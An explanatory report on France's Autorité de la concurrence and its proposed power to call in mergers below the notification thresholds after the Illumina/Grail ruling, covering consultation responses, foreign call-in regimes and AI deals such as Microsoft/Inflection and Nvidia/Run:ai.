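# The French competition authority's proposed power to review mergers below the notification thresholds

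## What gap did the Illumina/Grail ruling leave in French merger control?

The Autorité de la concurrence (the Autorité), France's independent competition authority, reviews mergers before they take effect and punishes cartels and abuses of a dominant position. Since late 2024 it has been working towards a *pouvoir d'évocation*, or call-in power, which would let it select a merger too small for compulsory review and order the companies to submit it. The plan goes back to September 2024, when the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case concerning two American companies, Illumina and Grail, and closed the only route by which France could have such a merger reviewed in advance.

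Under merger control, companies that plan to combine notify an authority, which examines whether the deal would harm competition. They complete the deal only once the authority has approved it, sometimes with conditions. The review comes first because a merger is hard to reverse after the businesses have pooled their staff, contracts and technology.

The rules apply to "concentrations". The EU Merger Regulation, as set out in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (grande chambre)* (2024), defines a concentration as a lasting change of control. This happens when two companies merge, or when one gains control of all or part of another through shares, assets, a contract or any other means. A small shareholding that brings no control is not a concentration.

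### The turnover test

French law uses turnover, meaning annual sales, to decide which mergers companies must notify. Article L. 430-2 of the French commercial code sets the thresholds, and the Autorité de la concurrence explains the current figures in *Implementation of Article 24 of French act 2026-403 on Economic Simplification* (2026). Since 1 September 2026, companies must notify a deal before completing it if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds 250 million euros and at least two of them each have turnover above 80 million euros in France. The earlier figures were 150 million and 50 million euros. Separate thresholds apply to retail and to the overseas territories, and the largest deals go to the European Commission, which has its own turnover thresholds.

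Suppose a technology group with 100 billion euros of turnover, 2 billion of it in France, buys a start-up that sells 5 million euros' worth of software a year, all of it in France. Their combined turnover far exceeds France's threshold of 250 million euros worldwide. But French law also requires at least two of the companies to have more than 80 million euros each in France, and the start-up does not, so the deal does not have to be notified there. It also falls below the Commission's thresholds, which always require at least two companies with more than 100 million euros each in the EU. The group can therefore sign and complete the deal on the same day.

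The price of the start-up doesn't affect whether the deal must be notified, and neither does the buyer's size once the buyer has met its part of the test. The start-up would also have escaped under the old 50 million euro threshold. Turnover measures current sales, which are a fair guide to the importance of a cement works but not of a laboratory whose product will reach the market in five years. This limitation explains the concern about predatory or "killer" acquisitions, in which an established firm buys a young one and so removes or absorbs a future competitor.

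### What the Autorité tried first

The Autorité took up the problem in October 2017 with a public consultation that asked, among other things, whether France needed a new threshold (see the law firm CMS's *Vers une réforme du droit français des concentrations*). In June 2018, in *Modernization and simplification of merger control*, the Autorité de la concurrence judged the existing turnover figures proportionate and declined to propose changing them. It conceded that digital and biotechnology companies with no turnover could sell for very large sums, and gave Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp as its example.

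Germany and Austria had just addressed that difficulty with a threshold based on the value of the deal. The Autorité de la concurrence ruled this out for France "at this stage". It reasoned that few deals were truly problematic, and that a value threshold would burden many harmless deals while still missing some harmful ones. It added practical objections in its paper for a new round of consultation in 2025, *Consultation publique sur les modalités d'introduction d'un système de contrôle des concentrations*. The value of a deal can be complicated to calculate, so companies would be unsure whether they had to notify and would face penalties if they guessed wrong. Some might also structure a deal to stay just under the threshold.

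The authority also rejected a return to a market-share threshold. A company can know its share only once the market has been defined, which is difficult without an earlier decision to rely on. Such a test would also miss mergers between companies at different levels of a supply chain, and purchases of innovative firms that do not yet hold a strong position. This last objection seems to apply whether a start-up is developing a me-too product or a new invention, because a start-up with nothing on sale has neither market share nor turnover.

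Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation offered a way round these difficulties without a new law. It allows a member state to ask the Commission to review a concentration below the EU thresholds if the deal affects trade between member states and threatens to affect competition significantly in the state that asks. The state has fifteen working days to make the request, counted from the notification or, if no notification is due, from the day it learns of the deal. Other states then have fifteen working days to join. The Autorité later said that it settled on this tool after the 2017 consultation, though its June 2018 announcement does not mention Article 22.

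That announcement opened a second consultation, on targeted national merger control. In a note titled *Réforme du droit des concentrations et contrôle ex post*, the Autorité de la concurrence outlined a power to subject completed deals to ordinary merger review if they raised "substantial competition concerns" in France. It envisaged a time limit of between six months and two years, guidelines defining a substantial concern, and perhaps a minimum combined worldwide turnover of 150 million euros. Its models included Sweden, Ireland and the United States. France did not legislate, and Article 22 remained the available tool.

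States' power to refer deals to the Commission was of little use for those below their own national thresholds, because the Commission had long advised against such referrals. On 11 September 2020 Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner for competition, announced that the Commission would accept them. The Autorité de la concurrence, in *L'Autorité se félicite de l'annonce de la Commission européenne* (2020), welcomed the change four days later as an answer to its own proposals.

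### The case

Illumina makes machines that read DNA, and Grail was developing blood tests for the early detection of cancer. Illumina had founded Grail and spun it off in 2016, according to Foo's Reuters report *Illumina wins Grail battle in blow to EU merger power*. It still held 14.5 per cent of Grail's capital when it agreed to buy the rest on 20 September 2020, nine days after Vestager's announcement. Foo puts the price at 7.1 billion dollars; the Autorité put it at about 8 billion. Grail had no turnover in the EU or anywhere else, so the companies did not have to notify the deal to the Commission or to any national authority in Europe.

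The Commission received a complaint about the deal in December 2020. On 19 February 2021 it invited the member states to refer the deal, and France did so on 9 March. Belgium, Greece, the Netherlands, Iceland and Norway joined the request. Iceland and Norway are outside the EU but can join through the agreement on the European Economic Area. The Commission accepted the request on 19 April.

In *La Commission européenne ouvre une procédure d'examen du rachat de Grail* (2021), the Autorité de la concurrence explained that Grail's rivals needed Illumina's sequencing machines to develop their own tests. The French concern was that Illumina, once it owned Grail, could raise the price of the machines for those rivals or lower the quality. The case that tested the new policy was therefore a dispute about access to a supplier, whereas in a textbook killer acquisition the buyer shuts the target down.

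Illumina challenged the Commission's jurisdiction before the EU's General Court and, in August 2021, completed the purchase before the review had ended, with arrangements to keep Grail separate. The General Court ruled for the Commission in July 2022. The Commission then prohibited the merger, ordered its reversal and fined Illumina for completing it early. *Illumina's Light on Article 22 EUMR* (Tzanaki, 2024) describes these steps as a first for a deal outside compulsory review. The fine was 432 million euros, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2024).

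On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment and annulled the decisions by which the Commission had accepted the case. The prohibition and the fine no longer stood as a result. By then, Illumina had already undone the purchase in June (Van Bael & Bellis, 2024).

### The Court's reasoning

The Commission argued that the words "any concentration" in Article 22 were clear enough to decide the case. The Court thought them too brief and general to be read alone, so it examined their origin. The Netherlands, which had no merger control when the EU drew up its first merger regulation in 1989, wanted the Commission to be able to examine mergers that harmed competition on Dutch territory, and lawyers still call the provision the Dutch clause. The legislators knew that some harmful mergers would escape whatever thresholds they chose, but the Court found no preparatory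 document showing that they meant Article 22 to catch those mergers.

The Court then reasoned that when a state with its own merger control refers a deal, the Commission's review replaces the national one, which presupposes that the state could have reviewed the deal itself. Advocate General Emiliou, who advised the Court, had put it more bluntly in a line that Tzanaki quotes: "no one can give what they do not have." The regulation's preamble supports the same reading. It refers to other member states "also competent" to examine the deal, and the Court said this phrase makes sense only if a state must be competent to make or join a request. This is perhaps the hardest of the textual arguments for the Commission to answer.

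The General Court had relied on another phrase in the preamble, which calls the referral rules a "corrective mechanism". According to the Court of Justice, the rules correct the division of cases between the Commission and national authorities, but do not extend to deals that neither can review. The Court of Justice identified two purposes for Article 22: to help states that have no merger control, and to spare companies several national procedures by sending a case to one authority.

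The Court of Justice of the European Union also gave great weight to legal certainty. In *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), it said that companies must be able to determine easily whether a deal needs review, by which authority and under what procedure. Turnover thresholds allow them to do so. The Commission had suggested that companies in doubt could informally notify every national authority in the European Economic Area, about thirty in total, but the Court considered this incompatible with an efficient system.

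Finally, the Court held that if the EU thresholds had become inadequate, only the EU legislature could revise them or create a safeguard mechanism for deals below them. The regulation contains a simplified procedure for revising the thresholds, so the Commission could not obtain the same result by reinterpreting Article 22. On national law, Cleary Gottlieb's *Illumina Grail ECJ rules European Commission lacks jurisdiction to review merger* quotes the English wording of the judgment: "it is open to the Member States to revise downwards their own thresholds." The Autorité later wrote that the Court had called for legislators to act, which overstates the ruling, because the Court said who could act if action proved necessary but left open whether it was.

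Lower thresholds would not have brought the Illumina/Grail merger under French review either, because the test requires two companies with sales in France and Grail had none. France has since raised its thresholds.

A call-in power avoids this difficulty and also restores access to Article 22 referrals. After the judgment, Vestager pointed out that Denmark, Italy, Latvia and Sweden can call in deals below their thresholds, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Illumina/Grail case*. Because their own law lets them review such deals, these states can still refer them to the Commission. French merger law doesn't cover deals below the thresholds, so France can neither review them in advance nor refer them. It can only review them afterwards, under the rules on cartels and abuse of dominance.

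It is harder to say how many deals fall into this gap. Tzanaki counts only three other cases in four years in which states used the new reading of Article 22: Qualcomm's purchase of Autotalks, a deal between the exchanges EEX and Nasdaq, and one between Microsoft and the start-up Inflection. This count leaves out any deals that companies dropped, or never attempted, because a referral was possible.

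On the day of the judgment, the Autorité de la concurrence (2024) said it would make full use of the rules on cartels and abuse of dominance against harmful mergers that escaped notification. It also said it would consider whether to strengthen its merger control powers under French law to reach problematic deals below the thresholds, "while taking care to preserve legal certainty for businesses".

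## What power did the Autorité propose, and how did respondents react?

On 14 January 2025 the Autorité de la concurrence opened a public consultation on three ways to handle mergers below the notification thresholds. It said that for several years it had seen a gradual rise in acquisitions of companies that were important to competition, or could become so, but whose sales were too low to trigger a review. Respondents had about a month to comment.

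### The three options

Option 1, the call-in power, would let the Autorité order companies to notify a deal below the thresholds if their combined turnover in France exceeded a certain floor and the deal threatened to affect competition in France significantly. The Autorité could issue the order before the deal was completed or within a limited time afterwards. It promised to publish guidelines and to let companies approach it if they were in doubt.

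French merger law already uses the name *pouvoir d'évocation* for another power. The law firm Freshfields, in its *Réponse à la consultation publique de l'Autorité du 14 janvier 2025* (2025), pointed out that the economy minister can take over a case after the Autorité has decided it, and rule on grounds such as industrial development or employment. In theory, the Autorité could call in a small deal and the minister could then take over the same case.

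Option 2 would have required companies to notify a merger if the Autorité or the Commission had prohibited an earlier merger by one of them, or had cleared it subject to commitments, meaning promises that remove a competition problem. Notification would also have been compulsory if one of the companies had been fined or had given commitments in an abuse of dominance case, or if the Commission had designated it a "gatekeeper", the status given to the largest online platforms under the EU's Digital Markets Act.

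The proposal was partly modelled on Swiss law. In Switzerland, a company must notify a merger if a final decision has found it dominant in a market and the merger concerns that market or a closely related one. The French version went further by also counting decisions under appeal and cases that had ended in commitments.

Option 3 was to change nothing and rely on after-the-fact review under the rules on cartels and abuse of dominance.

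### The outcome of April 2025

The Autorité published the consultation results on 10 April. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Mergers below the control thresholds* (2025) reports 26 replies, almost twice as many as in 2018, from law firms, companies, academics, trade bodies, consumer associations and campaign groups. Respondents strongly criticised Option 2 and viewed Option 1 more favourably, though they wanted more detail. Most thought after-the-fact review should remain an exception.

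Figures from the competition lawyers' association APDC (2025) help explain the hostility to Option 2. Since 1990 the Commission had cleared 508 mergers with commitments and prohibited 33. Since 2009 the Autorité had cleared 113 with remedies and prohibited two. Companies involved in any of those cases could have had to notify all their later mergers, however small or unrelated. More than 90 per cent of the Autorité's decisions with remedies between July 2019 and June 2024 concerned local markets, notably in retail, so the burden would have fallen on supermarket chains, while a drug company with no past remedies or prohibitions would have been exempt. APDC and Freshfields noted that Option 2 would not have caught Illumina/Grail.

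Another objection, on principle, was that the Autorité makes no finding that a company broke the law when it accepts commitments in an abuse case. Freshfields added that remedies are supposed to have solved the problem, so treating the company as suspect afterwards makes little sense.

Option 2 had some support. BEUC and UFC-Que Choisir, a European and a French consumer organisation, preferred it to the existing law in their *Réponse à la consultation publique de l'Autorité de la concurrence*, but ranked it below Option 1 because a company with no record can also make a harmful merger. France Digitale (2025), which represents more than 2,000 French start-ups and investors, opposed both options except for compulsory notification by gatekeepers. APDC thought even that was redundant, because gatekeepers must already inform the Commission of their planned mergers.

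The Autorité carried on with the call-in power alone and set four criteria for it:

- a turnover threshold that companies can easily assess;
- a link to French territory;
- a criterion for identifying a risk to competition in France;
- time limits that are clearly defined and short enough to give companies predictability.

In January, the floor was based on the parties' combined turnover in France. In April, the Autorité no longer specified combined turnover, and it listed the link to France separately. The change seems to respond to APDC's complaint that a large French buyer could meet a combined floor alone, even if the target had no link to France.

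The Autorité did not say in January or April how high the floor would be, whether the target would need its own sales, how long it would have to act or when that period would start. It planned to submit a proposal to the French public authorities during 2025. In late May, Giraud (2025) wrote in *L'Autorité de la concurrence va étendre ses pouvoirs* that the draft was still unpublished and a second consultation was unlikely. Delaunay and Portmann (2026), in *Concurrence vs. souveraineté*, introduced a round table in October 2026 by citing the "extension" of the Autorité's call-in power as a sign of modernisation, without giving a floor or a deadline.

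### Does France need the power?

Several respondents doubted that the gap was large enough to justify a new law. Freshfields counted only two deals, Illumina/Grail and Qualcomm/Autotalks, that the Autorité had referred to the Commission in the four years when it could refer below-threshold deals. It thought a law to catch one deal every two years would be disproportionate. APDC complained that the Autorité had not named any harmful deal that had escaped its review. AFEC, a competition law association whose members include judges, lawyers, economists and staff of the Autorité, observed that a rise in mergers involving important companies does not necessarily mean a rise in harmful ones. All three wanted a proper study of the problem first.

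That demand is fair, but the problem is probably larger than two referrals would indicate. Article 22 has a short deadline and covers only deals that affect trade between member states, so a chain's purchases of local clinics, made one at a time, would rarely have qualified.

Both sides drew on the same two studies. AFEC cited a study of the drug industry by Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, in which between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of acquisitions were killer acquisitions. It also cited a study by Gautier and Lamesch of 175 purchases by the big technology companies, and put the number of killer acquisitions among them at one. AFEC treated both studies as evidence that the risk might be fairly low, but said that the scale of the problem was still unknown. Digital Merger Watch, an international network of civil society and research organisations, used the first study to put the number of killer acquisitions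 at about 50 a year. It also cited the second study's finding that the buyer had discontinued the target's brand in over 60 per cent of the purchases.

The drug figures don't conflict, since a small share of a large number of deals can still be a lot. The brand figure is weaker evidence, because a buyer that drops a brand may have built the product into one of its own products. None of these numbers is specific to France. Digital Merger Watch gave a French example, AstraZeneca's purchase of Amolyt Pharma for a billion euros in 2024, which no authority appears to have reviewed. But Digital Merger Watch did not show that the deal had harmed competition.

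The consumer organisations BEUC and UFC-Que Choisir were as worried about "roll-ups", in which one owner buys many small local businesses, as about acquisitions of start-ups. Each purchase in a roll-up may be far too small to notify, but together they have the effect of one large merger. The organisations cited the Finnish competition authority, which compared medical clinics that had changed hands with clinics that had not, and found that prices at the acquired clinics rose by 10 to 20 per cent.

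AFEC wanted to confine the power to three kinds of target: start-ups with strong competitive potential, important innovators, and suppliers of key inputs to other industries. This narrower power would not cover acquisitions of local veterinary practices, where the consumer groups had the firmest evidence of harm.

Tzanaki, in *Towards a Merger Control Framework for Addressing Likely Harmful Below-Threshold Mergers*, made the broader case for Option 1. Fixed thresholds give companies a reason to propose harmful deals that fall just below them, and a call-in power removes that safe zone. It can deter harmful deals without burdening harmless ones if companies know when to expect it. She wanted France to review mergers with national or local effects itself and refer cross-border ones to the Commission, so that several states would not compete to examine the same deal.

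### Legal uncertainty

Most of the opposition was about uncertainty. Under the turnover thresholds, companies can check a few figures to find out whether they are free to complete a deal. Under a call-in power, they would also have to judge whether the deal might harm competition and whether the Autorité would agree with their assessment.

France Digitale said this particularly worries venture capital investors, whose funds raise money from institutions and individuals and spread it over many start-ups. About one start-up in ten does well enough to generate the fund's returns. The fund must then sell its stake to repay its own investors, who put the money into new funds. Stock market listings are scarce, so the buyer is often another company, which may stay away if it fears a review after completion. ACT | The App Association, a trade body for small software developers, added in its *Commentaires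 de ACT* (2025) that its members often start companies in the hope of selling them.

Giraud, a partner at the law firm Latham & Watkins, accepted the usual defence of call-in powers, that authorities use them in only a handful of cases a year, but objected that lawyers would still have to analyse every deal below the thresholds, "literally hundreds" a year. Freshfields expected many companies to notify voluntarily to be safe, and sellers to insist on it. It compared the result to the French system before 2001, when companies could either notify or risk the authorities taking up the case. France abandoned that system partly because it was unpredictable.

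The value of the promised guidelines is disputed. Freshfields argued that precise guidelines would constrain the Autorité, which contradicts the purpose of a discretionary power, and that nobody has ever managed to define a "significant" threat to competition exactly. Guidelines cannot settle the hard cases, but the Autorité would lose little by ruling out the many deals it would never want to review, and that would spare most small companies the analysis. Both APDC and Tzanaki asked for guidelines, although APDC opposed the power itself.

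Informal consultation could help a company with a doubtful deal more if the Autorité answered quickly and stood by its answer. APDC asked for a written reply within fifteen working days, based on much less information than a full notification requires. It also wanted a favourable reply to rule out later action under the rules on cartels and abuse of dominance, since a company could otherwise avoid one procedure and then face another. France Digitale likewise wanted a "comfort letter" that would prevent any later challenge.

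AFEC saw a practical difficulty with comfort letters, which would now have to address a merger's effects on competition and not only whether companies had to notify. If requesting a letter became as much work as notifying, companies would notify instead. A French letter also would not bind other authorities with call-in powers. In April the Autorité repeated its promise of guidelines but did not mention informal consultation, so that safeguard, the more useful of the two, is less certain.

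The existing law also carries risks for companies. Since the Court of Justice's 2023 *Towercast* judgment, competition authorities can treat a completed merger as an abuse of dominance, even years later. Companies cannot protect themselves by notifying in advance because they cannot notify deals below the thresholds, as ICC France, the French branch of the International Chamber of Commerce, noted. For this reason, AFEC preferred some change to none, although it doubted the need for reform.

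Companies might have more certainty than they do now if a call-in power replaced after-the-fact review for the deals it covered, but they would have less if it were merely added. Supporters and critics of the power disagreed most on this point. APDC, AFEC and France Digitale did not want the same deal to face both procedures, while Tzanaki valued after-the-fact review as a backstop with a longer time limit.

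### Floors and deadlines in other countries

The Autorité could draw on the experience of call-in regimes elsewhere. It counted ten in the European Economic Area, and Digital Merger Watch counted about forty worldwide, including those of the United States, China and Japan. The table compares three European systems with what respondents wanted for France. The foreign figures come mainly from APDC.

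| | Turnover floor | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €567 million combined, or €5 billion worldwide | Six months after completion |
| Denmark | About €7 million | Six months after completion (three months according to AFEC) |
| Ireland | None | 60 working days from announcement or the authority's discovery of the deal, failing which from completion |
| APDC's request | For example, €50 million for the buyer and €1 million for the target, both in France | 60 working days, on the Irish model |
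| AFEC's request | A combined worldwide figure, amount open | No more than six months after completion |
| France Digitale's request | €5 billion worldwide, as in Italy | Two months |

The two Danish figures may be counted from different starting points. AFEC lists Denmark among the countries where the period runs from the merger agreement, whereas APDC counts from completion. France Digitale cites Ireland as the model for its two-month period, although Ireland's sixty working days are closer to three months.

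The floors differ widely because they serve different purposes. Italy's higher floor limits the power to purchases by very large groups. Denmark's would expose many medium-sized companies to review, and Ireland has no floor, so companies there depend on the deadline for protection. An Italian-style floor would meet much of France Digitale's concern, because two start-ups could merge without facing review. The Autorité could still review the sale of a start-up to a global group, which is the case that most worries supporters of the power, but not purchases by a regional chain of clinics.

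More seriously, APDC's proposal would not cover Grail, which had no sales anywhere, if the target needed a million euros of sales in France. APDC seems to have seen this, since it suggested as a fallback that the Autorité could act if the target had concrete and realistic plans to develop in France within three years. That would reach more start-ups, but the test would then depend on a forecast instead of a figure that anyone can check. The consumer organisations would let the buyer's turnover alone satisfy the floor. Freshfields objected that this would put every acquisition by a large company at risk, and said it was not certain that even a combined floor would have caught Illumina/Grail and Qualcomm/Autotalks.

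APDC's first choice was a threshold based on the value of the deal, which the Autorité had already rejected. With one, companies would at least know before completion whether they had to notify, and no one would have to undo a finished merger. AFEC replied that the German authority had needed 36 pages of guidelines to explain how to apply such a threshold.

Respondents agreed more on deadlines. AFEC argued that after six months companies have usually spent heavily on combining their businesses and have changed how they sell. It also becomes harder to show that the merger, rather than something else, caused a change in the market. The starting point matters as much as the length, because a period that begins when the Autorité learns of a deal gives little protection to companies in an unannounced deal unless a final limit also runs from completion.

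APDC had a figure for how often such a power was used only in Norway. The Norwegian authority had used its power in eleven cases since 2014, about one a year, and had cleared most of those deals unconditionally or with limited commitments. APDC inferred that there were few harmful deals to catch. The figure also suggests that an authority with broad discretion can use it sparingly. But it leaves out the deals that companies abandoned or redesigned, and the cost of legal advice on all the others.

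The reform of the ordinary thresholds has since made the choice of floor more important. Parliament adopted higher thresholds in April 2026, as the Autorité de la concurrence's *Adoption du projet de loi de simplification de la vie économique* (2026) reported. APDC had asked the Autorité to take these as its starting point and, citing the Autorité's head of mergers, had expected them to remove about 30 per cent of notifications. Those deals now fall below the thresholds too, so a low floor would bring many of them back within the Autorité's reach.

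## How do AI start-up investments and acqui-hires figure in the argument?

The Autorité de la concurrence did not base its case for the call-in power on AI. Its January 2025 consultation paper does not mention AI, and its *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) gives the general aim of stopping takeovers of growing companies from harming competition. According to the Balanced Economy Project's *Submission to French Competition Authority on below-threshold mergers*, the civil society groups in Digital Merger Watch also argued in broad terms, about technology and life sciences.

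AI is relevant mainly because of events in 2024. In June, the Autorité published a study of generative AI in which it counted on Article 22 referrals to catch small deals that raised concerns. The Illumina/Grail ruling removed that option about ten weeks later, while the Commission was deciding whether to review Microsoft's hiring of most of an AI start-up's staff. Within two months of the ruling, Italy used its own call-in power to refer another AI deal to the Commission under Article 22.

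### What the Autorité said about AI deals in 2024

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video. Few companies can pay for the computing power, data and specialist staff needed to build a large one. Investment in the sector rose sixfold between 2022 and 2023, to more than 20 billion euros, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 24-A-05 on the competitive functioning of the generative artificial intelligence sector* (2024). Much of the money came from large technology companies. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and in the French company Mistral AI. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

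The Autorité considered such investments essential to the sector and did not object to them in themselves, but it saw several risks. An investor that shares in a start-up's revenue has less reason to compete with it, and may use the start-up's model instead of developing its own. An investor that rents out computing power may require the start-up to use only its service. It may also learn the plans of rivals that are customers of the start-up. The Autorité thought coordination more likely where one company held stakes in several competing developers, as Microsoft did, or where several large companies invested in the same developer.

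The Autorité was also concerned about large companies recruiting whole teams. Its examples were Microsoft's hiring of most of the 70 employees of the start-up Inflection, and its recruitment of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, whom OpenAI soon took back. So few people can build AI models that a start-up may be unable to compete once it has lost them. The Autorité thought merger control or the rules on abuse of dominance might apply. The start-up could also sue for unfair competition under French civil law if the recruiter had acted unfairly and disrupted its business. But the companies and organisations the Autorité consulted had no particular concerns about labour-market practices at the time, and it called only for vigilance.

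For deals below the thresholds, the Autorité described the Commission's policy on Article 22 as "an appropriate response". Three months earlier, Advocate General Emiliou had advised the Court of Justice to reject that policy, and the Autorité wrote that the issue would need reconsidering if the Court agreed with him. The *Towercast* judgment also allowed the Autorité to review such deals after the fact.

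The Autorité made ten proposals in its opinion, none of them for a new merger power. The closest was that gatekeepers should also disclose their minority investments in the target's sector when they inform the Commission of a planned merger.

The January 2025 consultation was in effect the reconsideration that the Autorité had foreseen, though it covered the whole economy. AI therefore figures in the origins of the call-in power, but the Autorité had not found that any particular AI deal harmed competition. It expressly declined to rule on whether the practices it described were lawful.

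### Who linked AI to the call-in power

The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, supported the call-in power in its *Consultation de l'Autorité de la Concurrence*. It argued that strong merger control would reduce Europe's dependence on the largest technology companies, especially in AI and cloud computing, where several dominant companies are competing to buy start-ups.

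It also cited the AI market in arguing against Option 2, under which a company would have had to notify mergers because of an earlier decision against it. Such decisions can take years. In a market that changes as fast as AI, one company might have a lead that rivals could not overcome by the time the duty applied.

The argument about speed is good, but the institute's evidence came from other industries. It cited Sanofi's 2020 purchase of the biotechnology company Principia, after which some of Principia's projects ended. It also cited Facebook's 2016 purchase of MSQRD, an app that added effects to users' faces, which Facebook closed four years later. These cases show that sizeable deals can escape review, but not how often purchases of AI start-ups cause harm. Facebook could also have closed MSQRD for ordinary commercial reasons.

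The institute described the danger of a "reverse" killer acquisition, in which the buyer abandons its own project after acquiring the target's. This danger fits AI partnerships well. The Autorité had raised much the same concern about investors that adopt a partner's model, although an investor can do this without gaining control of the partner.

In a 2025 paper for the OECD, the Autorité wrote that its earlier description of the AI sector still held. MLex's *AI chatbots to be scrutinized by French antitrust sector inquiry* reports that it has also opened an inquiry into AI chatbots. Such an inquiry can reveal partnerships but cannot extend the Autorité's merger powers. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale in May 2026, its representatives still described merger control as covering transactions above the thresholds.

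Participants at the G7's 2024 competition summit, chaired by Italy, also discussed partnerships between digital giants and innovative companies, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. The Autorité and the economy ministry's competition directorate hosted the summit in Paris on 4 December 2026. Its theme was key inputs into AI, according to the Autorité's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In its 2024 opinion, the Autorité counted skilled staff among those inputs, along with computing power and data.

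### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection was an American start-up that had built a chatbot called Pi and a foundation model, a large general-purpose system on which companies build AI products. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it was hiring two of Inflection's three co-founders. It also offered jobs to most of the staff and took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. Inflection reportedly waived any legal claim over the hiring. Lawyers call such a deal an acqui-hire. The buyer hires a start-up's key people and often licenses its technology, but does not buy the company.

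The European Commission (2024) nevertheless treated it as a concentration. It reasoned that the agreements covered everything needed to transfer Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots to Microsoft. Inflection had also announced on the same day that it would move to a different business, an AI studio. The Commission concluded that these facts together amounted to a structural change in the market, even though Microsoft had bought no shares and Inflection remained free to license its technology to others.

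The deal was below the EU thresholds, and the companies had not notified it in any member state. In July 2024, after questioning both companies, the Commission concluded that the deal met the conditions of Article 22 and invited member states to refer it. Seven did, but the Commission's statement does not list them, so we cannot tell from it whether France was one.

The Dutch competition authority (ACM) did disclose its request, in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*. It feared that Microsoft had removed an innovative newcomer from the chatbot market, leaving consumers and businesses with less choice. But the deal did not meet the Dutch thresholds, and ACM, like the Autorité, had no power to review deals below them.

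After the Court's ruling on 3 September, all seven states withdrew their requests, and on 18 September the Commission announced that it would take no decision. Critics had called the Commission's referral policy regulatory overreach, according to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024), and the Court had largely agreed with them on the law.

The Commission had decided that the deal was a concentration, but it never assessed whether the deal harmed competition. ACM's chairman, Martijn Snoep, acknowledged that the effects on Dutch consumers were not yet known. He asked for a call-in power so that ACM could review such deals itself or, if they affected several countries, refer them to the Commission.

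### Nvidia and Run:ai

Italy already had a call-in power, and in 2024 it used it on Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai. Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips, and Run:ai is an Israeli start-up whose software helps companies share those chips among many tasks. *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (Boyce, 2026) puts the price at 700 million dollars, but the deal did not reach the EU thresholds because Run:ai's revenue was negligible.

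The Italian authority ordered Nvidia and Run:ai to notify their deal in Italy, then asked the Commission to take over the review under Article 22. Because Italian law allowed the authority to review the deal, the request appeared to satisfy the Illumina/Grail ruling. The Commission accepted the request on 31 October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Nvidia filed suit challenging EC's investigation of the Run:ai Labs acquisition*. It later approved the purchase after finding no competition concerns in the European Economic Area, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*.

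*Catch me if you can*, by the law firm Weil, describes this as a change of approach by the Commission. After it had to give up its policy of accepting referrals from any state, the Commission began to encourage referrals from states with call-in powers.

Nvidia sued the Commission in January 2025 for accepting the case, even though the deal had been approved. According to the EUR-Lex notice of the action, Nvidia objected that Italy's powers were "loosely defined", discretionary and applied after the fact, and that a referral based on them was contrary to the Illumina/Grail ruling. It also argued that Italy had made its request too late. At the hearing in March 2026, Nvidia accused the Commission of another "unlawful attempt" to expand its powers, according to MLex's *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an 'unlawful attempt' to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*.

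The Commission can cite the earlier ruling's remark that member states may lower their own thresholds, and Nvidia can cite the ruling's requirement of legal certainty.

The General Court allowed France, seven other EU states and Norway to intervene in support of the Commission in its court battle with Nvidia, according to *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle* (Boyce and Crofts, 2025). The Chamber of Progress, an American technology lobby, is supporting Nvidia.

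EU judges asked Nvidia why it had not challenged Italy's call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*). The question may point to a narrow ruling. If national courts decide whether a call-in is valid, the General Court could uphold the referral without deciding how precise a call-in power must be.

The case was still undecided on 18 June 2026. That day Geoffrey Gray, a member of the Irish competition authority, said that if the Commission lost and states therefore could not refer the deals they had called in, several authorities might review the same deal at different times. Boyce reports that Gray counted nine EU countries with call-in powers and another twelve expected to get them. Gray added that nearly all of the nine, apart from Italy, had called in only one merger.

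If the Commission lost only because Italy missed a deadline, a French call-in power could still lead to referrals. If it lost because the court objected to discretionary powers themselves, the Autorité could review an AI deal's effects in France but could not refer the case to the Commission. The power would then be much less useful against deals like those of Microsoft and Nvidia, whose effects extend well beyond one country.

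### Three kinds of AI deal

A call-in power would let the Autorité review the purchase of a start-up with less than 80 million euros of sales in France. But the power would still apply only if someone gained control of the start-up, which Article L. 430-1 of the French commercial code, like EU law, defines as the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company's strategy. If that test were met, the four criteria of April 2025 would then apply: the turnover floor, the link to France, the risk to competition and the time limit.

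**An outright purchase** easily meets the control test. In September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, for 13 billion dollars (Ossowski, 2026, *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?*). Ossowski expected the deal's size to attract regulators' attention. But if Hugging Face's French sales were below 80 million euros and the deal also fell below the EU thresholds, France would need a call-in power to review it in advance.

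The Autorité could probably make a case that Nvidia buying Hugging Face would pose a risk to competition. Its 2024 opinion described Hugging Face as the reference marketplace for open models and reported concern about the sector's dependence on Nvidia's programming software. The Autorité could ask whether Nvidia would use the marketplace to favour models designed for its own chips. French customers might provide the required link to France, and a public announcement would make the time limit easy to apply.

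The turnover floor is the harder criterion to meet, especially for a company like Run:ai with almost no sales. Nvidia alone could meet Italy's alternative floor of 5 billion euros in worldwide turnover. APDC's suggested floor also required the target to have French sales, so it would probably have excluded Run:ai.

A minority stake without control fails the first test. The Autorité could not call it in, however large the investor or serious the risk, so the power would not cover many of the investments that most worried the Autorité in 2024.

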